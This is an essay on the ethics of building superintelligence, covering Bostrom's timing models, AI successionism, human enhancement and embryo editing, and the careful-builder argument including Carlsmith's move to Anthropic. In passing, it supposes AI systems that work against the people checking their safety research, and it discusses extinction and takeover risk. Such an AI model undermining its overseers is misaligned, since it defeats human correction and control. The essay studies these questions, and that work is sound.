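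By "normal" they mean that AI will transform society over decades, the way electricity and the internet did, as companies turn new methods into products and people slowly reorganise their work around them. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that biology does not fix the limits of human ability, because people become more capable by mastering tools, including AI. An advance in AI therefore often makes both people and machines more capable. They accept that computers are far better than people at chess, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess.

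In the guide, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Customers, managers, regulators and voters stand between the laboratory and the public, and all of them can influence the result. On this account, no single act of development decides humanity's future, so there is no last step that calls for holding builders to a stricter standard. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. In a set of slides on the same thesis, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

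In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to announce a research organisation called STABL. Their essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), concedes much to people who expect AI to change everything. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring it the first item on their research agenda. They also say existing institutions need serious reform and criticise people who simply want to protect the status quo.

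Not all of this is new, since the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity. The clearest change is in their view of self-improvement. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had said the AI community was nowhere close to it and that they saw little reason to discuss it. Now they want early warning of it, though they do not predict it will happen soon. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

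Kapoor and colleagues deny that superintelligence would remove the obstacles between an invention and its effects. They think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more than the speed of progress in AI. For example, if an AI discovered a thousand drugs, patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, unless people found a way to run trials faster. They also deny that slowing AI development is the main way to keep people safe. In their view, many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would be all-powerful.

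These obstacles are a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden abundance. They are less reassuring about extinction, because a hostile machine would not have to wait for a regulator's approval as a drug company does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The safety argument rests on their belief that people can control an AI even if its goals are wrong, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. They also say that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. A builder who uses their work to justify an ordinary standard is therefore relying on one disputed view of how hard AI will be to control.

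In a September 2026 comment on Anthropic's progress in automating its research, Narayanan predicted that people would keep the tasks that are too hard to specify and hand over. He called this human bottleneck essential to staying in control. "Full" self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it, could remove the bottleneck. He doubted that such a loop would produce a superintelligence, but he thought it a better target for regulation than superintelligence. Narayanan, a leading defender of the view that AI is normal, now wants special rules for something very close to the act that Minsky warned about.

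One can also oppose restraint while thinking that AI is nothing like earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls it "deeply wrong" to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Yet it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct because Western countries must not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up their attacks.

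### Delay as the thing to justify

The older case for speed is that people are dying now, and in 2000 Yudkowsky cited the daily death toll as a reason to hurry. The argument was that if a superintelligence could end most of those deaths, anyone who could bring it about sooner and did not was failing the people who would die in the meantime. Yudkowsky has since come to oppose building it.

Bostrom has become more favorable to building superintelligence since his 2014 book. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian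 roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises the average person's life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × (years left if the launch succeeds) > (years left without it).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that rate never rose with age, the average person would live another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)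 × 1,400 > 40, so *p* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% figure depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it gave people 1,400 years that were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 98.6%. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could stop ageing should doubt the 97%, even if they accept the rest of the model.

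### How long to wait

The 97% figure leaves out the option of launching later, when it is safer, which most cautious people prefer. Bostrom's next model includes this option. In it, 1 person in 40 dies each year before launch and 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion every year.

Waiting one more year has three effects. People who survive the year have lived it. Some die before the launch and lose their chance of a very long life. Everyone else faces a lower risk when the launch comes. Waiting is worthwhile until the second effect outweighs the other two, which happens when the risk has fallen to

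*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400) and *r* is the speed of safety progress. (If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).) Putting numbers into Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
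|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress favours launching at once, since waiting achieves so little, while very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. Where the risk starts at 20% or 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best policy for existing people is to launch immediately.

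Bostrom's formula assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. The real number, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Suppose the risk from launching is 10% and falls by a tenth each year. About 170,000 people then die during a day's delay, but the delay also lowers the risk by enough to save about 230,000 people on average. Launching at once is still best under Bostrom's formula. With the real death rate for the coming year, it would be best to wait until the risk was about 6%. The correction matters less in his more elaborate models. Even when he assumed in those models that medicine had nearly abolished death from ageing before the launch, the best pause usually grew only moderately.

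Those models also vary how much people value future years. If people discount future years by 3% a year, it is usually better to wait longer, because a life of many centuries becomes much less attractive. If life after the launch is much better than life now, it is better to launch sooner. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and when Bostrom accounts for this, the best policy also becomes more cautious.

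The advice to hurry and then pause rests on the assumption that the speed of safety research changes over time. Once the system exists, researchers can study it directly and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom therefore assumes several weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. A month of waiting adds the most safety just after the system is built. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years.

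If the planner can also control the speed of development, it is often best to go faster than the world otherwise would. In one case, the system would otherwise have arrived in five years, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years. The time saved before the system exists offsets the pause afterwards.

In another model, nobody knows how risky the system is, and researchers learn about it through tests. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes nine tests in ten, so researchers can use the tests to detect a terrible system but can hardly use them to tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and to keep working if they don't. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

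A builder who accepts all this still faces a heavier standard. She has to estimate the risk, know how fast it is falling, and stop when her company is closest to success.

### Replies to Bostrom

*Optimal Timing* shocked Häggström, partly because Bostrom had done so much to make extinction a serious subject. Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. This paper counts only people alive now, and that choice determines whether delay is justified. About 62 million people die during a year's delay. If only the present eight billion count, the delay is worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If 10¹⁶ future people count as well, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough.

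Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the wider analysis for future work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He imagines Bostrom telling critics that the paper makes no recommendations and only follows one assumption to its conclusion, while readers take it as advice to hurry. He thinks Bostrom must answer for publishing this half of the analysis first, when there may not be time to publish the rest. But Häggström has also long been uneasy about letting politicians act on the other half, which counts vast numbers of future people, so he does not simply want Bostrom to return to his earlier calculations.

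Häggström's next objection is that most people do not want what the model assumes they want. He expects that most people would refuse, in rude terms, to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. They also care about their descendants and about humanity continuing. Bostrom does consider how people feel about one another, and suggests that old people's wish for delay for their grandchildren's sake roughly cancels out young people's wish for speed for their grandparents' sake, but this covers only people who already exist. Bostrom also notes that people's stated preferences may not match their interests. Häggström considers it extreme paternalism to override their preferences on that ground.

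The surgery comparison is open to a similar objection, since surgeons get their patients' consent first. Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom does not mention consent.

An average can also hide who gains and who loses. In the simplest model, nearly everyone should accept nearly any risk. A person with 60 years left would tolerate a 95.7% risk, and a person with 5 years left would tolerate 99.6%. They disagree much more about timing, because a healthy child can wait twenty years for a safer launch and an 80-year-old probably cannot. Bostrom accepts that this conflict is real, and argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since old, sick or poor people have less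 to lose and less time to wait.

That conclusion assumes the worst off would get the treatment. Suppose that only one person in ten did, and the rest lived out their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the formula would still permit a risk of 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom says that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but he sets that question aside.

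He generally answers such objections by saying that the paper is not a full moral verdict. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date and attempts to change it have other effects. For example, a pause could drive the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. This is a fair limit to place on a model, but it also means that the model cannot establish a duty to build. Anyone arguing for that duty would have to add that future people do not count, that everyone would share the benefits, and that builders may expose others to the risk without asking them.

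A duty to build would also have to fall on someone in particular. Builders often excuse their part in creating the danger by saying that another company would do the same work if they stopped. If this is true, the other company would also save the same lives, and a builder who chose not to build would have failed hardly anyone. She cannot consistently use this excuse and also claim that she must build because people would die without her work.

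### Humanity's successors

Bostrom counts human extinction as the worst result of the launch. A small group, whom Häggström calls AI successionists, would not mind if AI replaced humanity, and some would welcome it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book. He thought they would inherit human culture and carry it further than biology allows, and that people should be as proud of them as parents are of children who outdo them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has urged people to prepare for the succession instead of resisting it.

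Successionists consider it a prejudice to care more about a mind because it is made of flesh. They argue that every generation gives way to another, and people do not usually regard this as a catastrophe. If machines could understand more, feel more and live in places that would kill us, refusing to create them would deprive the universe of better lives than ours. A builder's highest duty would therefore be to the new minds, ahead of protecting humanity's position.

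Even if all of that is right, it does not justify building just any superintelligence. A machine that turned the Earth into paperclip factories and felt nothing would not count as our heir. Successionists therefore have reason to want proof, before the last step, that the new minds will be conscious and have good lives, and nobody yet knows how to provide it. Their comparison with parents is also limited, because children normally outlive their parents without killing them. Someone could hope that machines will one day surpass us in every way and still think that the people alive now are entitled to live out their lives.

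## The same dispute over human enhancement

Humanity's heir might also be an enhanced human. Vinge thought that improving human minds was probably an easier route to the Singularity than building a machine. On that route, geneticists, fertility doctors, makers of brain implants and sometimes parents might have a special obligation.

Nobody has yet created a person with greater-than-human abilities. Intelligence depends on many genes and on how a child grows up, and experts quoted in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) doubt that gene editing could raise it much. But philosophers have argued for years about the moral obligations of those who enhance humans, and geneticists had to take a position in 2018, when a scientist edited human embryos and started pregnancies with them.

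### Agar's line

Agar, who told people not to worry about superintelligence, objects strongly to some kinds of human enhancement. He distinguishes moderate enhancement, which raises an ability "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", from radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that. A review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes both definitions. A drug that gave an average student the memory of the best student in her year would be moderate, while an implant that let her recall every page she had ever seen would be radical.

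Agar accepts some moderate enhancement and rejects all radical enhancement. One of his reasons is that people value their achievements by human standards. Spectators admire a marathon runner because they know roughly what it is like to run, and they would lose interest in someone who finished in five minutes. A radically enhanced person might similarly lose touch with much of what had made her life worth living. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar also worries that "post humans" could enslave the rest of humanity. They might not think this wrong, just as we justify sacrificing animals in medical research by saying that we matter more.

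The worry about achievement does not apply to AI, because a machine has no human life to give up. The worry about domination applies to machines at least as well as to enhanced humans, so it is odd that Agar was so relaxed about them. He would presumably reply that people can correct a clumsy machine as it develops.

Someone who does not share Agar's complete opposition to radical enhancement could still use his fear of domination to argue that it should face a heavier burden than moderate enhancement. Radical enhancement produces a new kind of person and exposes everyone else to whatever that person turns out to want, while moderate enhancement produces a kind that society already knows how to live with.

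The line is hard to maintain, however, because what is "currently possible" changes. The longest recorded human life lasted 122 years. If each generation extended the maximum by a tenth, every step would be close to what was possible at the time, and after eight generations people could live more than 260 years. To prevent this, Agar would have to measure every enhancement against the people of today and justify holding later generations to our limits.

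### Buchanan and literacy

The philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that biomedical enhancement calls for a separate standard. He defines it as a deliberate intervention that acts directly on the body or brain to improve a normal human capacity or create a new one. People can also enhance their minds by other means, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Beyond Humanity?* gives literacy as his example. Writing lets people keep far more information than they could remember, and it lets them learn from people who died centuries ago. Buchanan made the same point about numeracy, science and computers in an Atlantic interview that Man Without Qualities' *Cognitive Enhancement* (2012) reproduces.

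He calls the opposing view "BME exceptionalism", after the initials of biomedical enhancement. According to *Better Than Human* in the Washington Independent Review of Books, he means the idea that an enhancement is "off the moral scale" just because it involves biology. He also expects enhancements to benefit people who don't receive them. As *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) explains, literacy is more useful when other people can read too, and many biomedical enhancements may work the same way.

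Literacy is a better comparison than it first appears, because adults impose it on children without their consent, it changes how they think for the rest of their lives, and nobody asked its inventors to prove it was safe. But a bad reading lesson does little damage and the next teacher can correct it, whereas a mistake in an embryo's DNA may affect every cell of a child's body and pass to her own children. Buchanan can accept this difference because it concerns the size and permanence of the risk. His argument rules out a stricter standard for enhancement as such, but allows one for any act, biological or not, that might do irreparable harm to people who never agreed to it.

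### Intelligence without better character

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu saw a danger in enhancement well below Agar's line. In 2008 they argued that making people cleverer without making them morally better would increase the risk of mass killing, even if every enhanced person stayed within the normal human range. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims in their argument:

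- It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
- Scientific progress, which cleverer people would speed up, lets ever smaller groups kill millions.
- Any very large population includes a few people who want to do so.
- Nobody can yet improve human morality enough to prevent it.
- Until somebody can, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem.

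They concluded that research on raising intelligence must go together with research on improving moral character, by biological means if education is not enough. They wanted to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and thought a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory.

Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon that could kill everyone. The chance that at least one person would use it is 0.1% if a thousand people can make it, and 63% if a million can. A treatment that reduced the number of such people by nine-tenths would lower the 63% to about 10%, but the chance would return to 63% if ten million people could make the weapon. Moral improvement would therefore have to keep pace with the spread of the technology to stop the risk from rising.

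John Harris, a philosopher who favours enhancement, attacked Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. They had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a few minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save so many so fast. Harris answered with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 helped to overpower a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. He added that vaccination had saved people from smallpox on at least the scale on which the disease had killed them.

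Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that Schuringa could save those lives only because somebody else had put them in danger. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few ever get the chance to save one. A life also depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it. Their argument is the stronger one where extinction is concerned, because a single act could cause what they call "Ultimate Harm", the end of all worthwhile life on Earth, while no single rescue could make humanity safe for ever.

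Harris's argument about delay is stronger. While the world waits for moral enhancement, people go on dying of things that cleverer scientists might have prevented. Many possible catastrophes would come from asteroids, new diseases or incompetence rather than malice. Persson and Savulescu agreed that better morals would not be enough, and denied that they wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They wanted both, with some of the extra scientific ability used to find ways to enhance morality. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend Harris's point by arguing that delaying cognitive enhancement would also hold back moral enhancement. They propose that people who want cognitive enhancement should first accept moral enhancement.

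Harris also thought biological treatment might take away the freedom to do wrong, and that there is no virtue in doing right without it. He preferred education, since prejudices such as racism rest partly on false beliefs. Persson and Savulescu replied that people often know what is right and fail to do it. In their view, someone made kinder by treatment would act for the same reasons as someone who was already kind, and would be just as free.

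Even if Persson and Savulescu are right about the danger, it is hard to say what an enhancer should do. They admit that finding an effective treatment may take too long. For now, an enhancer could only pay for research or stop her own work. It is also unclear why the duty should fall on her alone. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes Persson and Savulescu's view that it will be bad for us if knowledge keeps growing, even "by traditional means". If so, universities add to the danger too. Buchanan's comparison with literacy then implies that either enhancement needs no special standard or much of ordinary education needs one as well.

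### What He Jiankui did

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter human cells. The girls' father had HIV. A court later revealed the birth of a third edited child, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

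The edit counts as an enhancement under Buchanan's definition, because it was meant to give the girls a resistance that most people lack. It falls on the moderate side of Agar's line, since some people are born with a mutation that disables the same gene. Yet scientists around the world condemned it, so they cannot have objected that it went too far beyond the human range.

Critics found the experiment wrong by several standards. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* explains that none of them had a doctor's licence. The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time.

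*Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* points out that the girls did not need the edit, because doctors already had ways to stop a father passing HIV to his children. According to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, the parents received payments and services worth $40,000, which may have clouded their judgement, and nobody told them about the alternatives when they consented. In *Gene-edited babies*, Wang and Yang (2019) accused He Jiankui of lacking basic medical ethics and the necessary understanding of genetics.

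He Jiankui had also ignored a statement from an international summit in 2015. The statement called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

Nearly all of these faults violate the ordinary standard. People would also condemn an unlicensed surgeon who paid patients to have an operation they did not need. The requirement of societal consensus is different, because nobody demands it for a new heart drug. It resembles the heavier standard that some people want for AI. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets the same two conditions, safety and public support.

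### Embryos that stay in the laboratory

The summit's two conditions applied to clinical use, not to research on embryos that nobody would implant. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, who chaired the industry group Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and several co-authors had asked colleagues not to edit human reproductive cells even in the laboratory. Medical Brief's *'Don't edit the human germ line' call* reports that they feared a public backlash would delay other, more responsible uses of gene editing.

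That view did not prevail. In April 2015 the Chinese scientist Junjiu Huang published an experiment on fertilised eggs with an extra set of chromosomes, which could not have become babies. The paper caused fierce controversy, but a scientific journal published it, whereas He Jiankui's work led to prison. In 2019 specialists from seven countries called for a moratorium only on changing sperm, eggs or embryos "to make genetically modified children", as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019).

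Geneticists had thus adopted something close to the view that only the last step needs a stricter standard. This was probably because an edited embryo that never leaves the dish will not grow into a person who can suffer from a mistake in the editing, and will have no descendants to inherit it.

A team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University tested this arrangement in June 2026 by releasing a preprint on edited human embryos. They used base editing, a more precise relative of CRISPR that swaps single letters of DNA and cuts only one strand. Scientific American reports that the embryos had no large deletions, but that most were mosaics, with genetic differences between their cells. The embryos stopped developing if the team delivered the editing machinery as RNA, and survived only if they delivered it as protein. The team never meant to start a pregnancy and called clinical use premature.

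Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher who was not involved, told the magazine that the work was "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Egli disagreed, because the experiment had revealed toxic effects that nobody could justify without a medical need. Each has a point. The experiment showed which delivery method works, and suggested that editing within 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation might prevent mosaicism, so it will help anyone who wants to make an edited baby. But it also produced some of the best evidence that nobody should make one yet. A ban on laboratory work would have prevented both results.

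### The moratorium and the new companies

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. They argued that nobody can yet make it safe, that few patients need it and that there is no ethical consensus. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) also proposes denying funding and academic credit to researchers who pursue unsanctioned work, and restricting access to the equipment. These measures would affect people well before any pregnancy. The organisations have an interest in the moratorium because many of their members develop treatments that compete with embryo editing. But the organisers of an international summit in 2023 had also found the evidence for safety inadequate.

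The call did not stop entrepreneurs. That summer Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she had named her embryo-editing company Manhattan Project because she saw ending genetic disease as a mission on the same scale. In October 2025 Lucas Harrington announced Preventive, which has about $30 million and whose backers include Altman, according to Business Standard (2025). A third company, Bootstrap Bio, made intelligence part of its pitch, asking on its website why "only the smart" should have "access to smart genes". The three organisations behind the call repeated it in November 2025.

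Two of the three companies have since closed. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Bootstrap Bio has shut down, and that Tie blamed the end of her company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, on a conflict between its founders. In March 2026 she launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, on severe inherited diseases. It describes itself as "solely focused on research". Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that it was testing its technology on cells in September.

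Preventive also says it wants to correct devastating diseases, and promises not to run human trials until it has established safety. It cannot run them in the United States, because Congress has for about a decade stopped the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos. Undark reports that the company has considered the United Arab Emirates as a location.

The two surviving companies' stated aims are therefore medical, but editing is the only option for few patients. Most couples at risk can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help those whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry concluded that heritable editing is "only for enhancement". Paula Amato, a fertility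 doctor who advises Preventive, sees another possible market in couples who produce only a few embryos. The founders may be sincere, but with so few patients, investors who want a large return will have a reason to look beyond disease.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Embryo editors and AI builders both impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. A child cannot consent to an edit, and neither can her descendants. The editor deliberately adds a new risk to those that come with the genes every child inherits without consent. In one respect AI builders have less excuse, because most of the people they endanger are alive and could be asked.

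Tests can't fully establish safety in either case. A doctor can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo, and if the embryo is a mosaic, those cells may be fine while others carry a dangerous error. Similarly, AI developers' tests never cover every situation.

The effects of both can also become irreversible, but they spread at very different speeds. Suppose an edit changes one of a child's two copies of a gene. Each of her children has an even chance of inheriting the edit, so if carriers have two children on average, the expected number of carriers in each generation stays at one. Even if the edit led carriers to have four children on average, there would be only about 16 carriers in the fourth generation after hers, roughly a century later. A company can copy an AI model onto thousands of computers in a day.

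Editing each child is also a separate decision. A bad edit could ruin one life and harm a family for generations, but it could not kill everyone, and doctors could study the first children for decades before editing more. Strict medical rules and long follow-up might therefore be enough for the first few cases, though they would not be enough for a superintelligence. They are less likely to be enough if thousands of clinics start editing at once. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that many parents might use enhancement reluctantly, because other parents were doing so. The greatest effects could then come from many private choices, with no single final step that anyone could control.

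Brain implants would be a closer parallel to AI than genetic enhancement, because an adult could receive one in a day and its manufacturer could change the software in every user's implant overnight.

Inheritance is slow, which also limits what enhancement can do about AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group behind the Berkeley conference, thinks AI will probably destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation could prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar suggestion about genetically engineered geniuses. But a child conceived in 2027 would not turn twenty until about 2048, so the plan works only if somebody holds back superintelligence for at least two decades.

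## Who may take the last step

Anyone who wants to delay superintelligence for two decades has to say who may end the delay. One answer is that the most careful builders should take the last step, because somebody less careful will if they don't. The other is that no private group, however careful, may take it without the public's permission.

### The most careful builders

In the early 2000s, the Singularity Institute expected a small team to take the last step. Yudkowsky wanted to write a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself into a superintelligence, and in a note to *The Plan to Singularity* he suggested that this might take fewer resources than he had thought. His recruiting document from about 2002, "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", set requirements that even the best programmers on the planet might not meet. Everyone else could give money or try for one of a few lesser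 programming jobs.

Yudkowsky thought that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, and that the danger comes from people who might do it by accident. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he warned that with enough computing power, people might build a powerful AI by brute force without understanding it, and that nobody could make an AI benevolent that way. He also knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. If he was right, a public vote cannot make a launch safe, because it cannot give the builders the understanding they lack.

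But applicants had to judge themselves. People close to the institute later recalled that more than one brilliant candidate never got in touch because they feared they weren't good enough. Self-assessment turns away modest people and lets through anyone who is confident, which is the opposite of what is needed for work where overconfidence could be fatal.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the builders had no one's permission. In *Above Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that only the knowledge that "the empty skies offer no higher authority" could excuse such an act. He also did not think good motives would clear the builder if it went wrong, writing elsewhere that having an ethical duty to do something "does not absolve me of the consequence".

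OpenAI turned the careful-builder argument into a promise in its 2018 charter. The company worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A company that only wanted to win would have no reason to offer this. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough, and the promise did not apply to careless rivals, which give a company the most reason to race.

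Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that position to others. A company with a leading model can study the dangers directly, and governments and rivals are more likely to listen to it.

Suppose the last step carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if a careful company takes it and a 30% risk if its rival does, and that whoever goes first stops the other from trying. If the rival is otherwise certain to go ahead, the careful company lowers the risk from 30% to 10% by going first. But if there is only a one in five chance that the rival would ever act, the risk from standing aside is 6%, and going first raises it to 10%. Going first lowers the risk only if the chance that the rival would act is greater than one in three, which is the careful company's risk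 divided by its rival's. The case for going first therefore depends on estimates of how likely the rival is to act and how much safer one's own company is, and a company that wants to build has a motive to exaggerate both.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long essay about leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied advanced AI for about seven years, to join Anthropic. His new job was to help design the document that sets out Claude's character and how it should behave. In the essay he also criticised the whole enterprise he was joining.

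Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause, or play an important part in causing, human extinction or a complete loss of human power, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

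In his view, nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the past year working out the most promising plan he could find, and it came down to getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that controlling a superintelligence turns out not to require rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, AIs that fall short of superintelligence would have to make those advances. Their results would become harder and harder to check, and some of the AIs might be working against the people checking.

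He did not believe that medical or economic benefits could justify this risk at present. He thought this was probably true even for somebody who cares only about herself, since she would do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. (Bostrom's models often recommend a pause of up to a few years, so the two philosophers are closer than they sound.)

The only kind of justification Carlsmith still found viable was that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He warned that people can misuse this argument, for example when they mainly want to be part of the action. He also thought the problem had a clear solution in principle, which was for the world to coordinate and enforce limits so that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic,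 to try.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought a leading AI company could do some good that outsiders can't, such as doing safety research on the most capable models, showing the public how those models misbehave, and supporting regulation with a developer's authority. He judged that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that they outweighed its part in speeding up the race, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. The AI industry looked worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. He admitted that this exercise can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

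Carlsmith thought some people could be right to work on safety at Anthropic even if the company does more harm than good. He took a similar view of people he knew at institutions he considered worse. So convincing him that the company was harmful would not have settled whether he should leave.

Carlsmith also considered whether Anthropic should stop on its own. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a company could reason that it should act as it wants every company to act. He replied that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so they would not stop because Anthropic did. But he thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He wished he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial momentum.

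Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, said he would want to stop development if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what stopping could achieve, since the world might take the warning seriously or might dismiss it and keep racing. He did not think he could name in advance a test result that would settle the question. This is a reasonable way to think about consequences, but it means that a careful builder might keep working on a machine that could be deadly, on the grounds that nobody else would stop if it did.

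Another reader objected to Carlsmith's taking shares in Anthropic, because any decision that puts safety ahead of profit, such as leaving the race, could cost shareholders a great deal of money. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for the company's leaders. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role changed. He hoped to give some of the money away, but said openly that he also wanted it for security, freedom and his family. The careful-builder argument depends on the public trusting the judgement of people in this position, and Carlsmith is among the more candid of them.

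### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

The careful-builder argument compares builders with one another, which Yudkowsky came to believe was the wrong comparison. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes realising in late 2002 what an AI he had proposed in 1997 would really have done. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed and tolerating the risk of a basic mistake. He now saw that taking this risk would have killed him, and that he was "not being graded on a curve", so even the best project in the world could still kill everyone.

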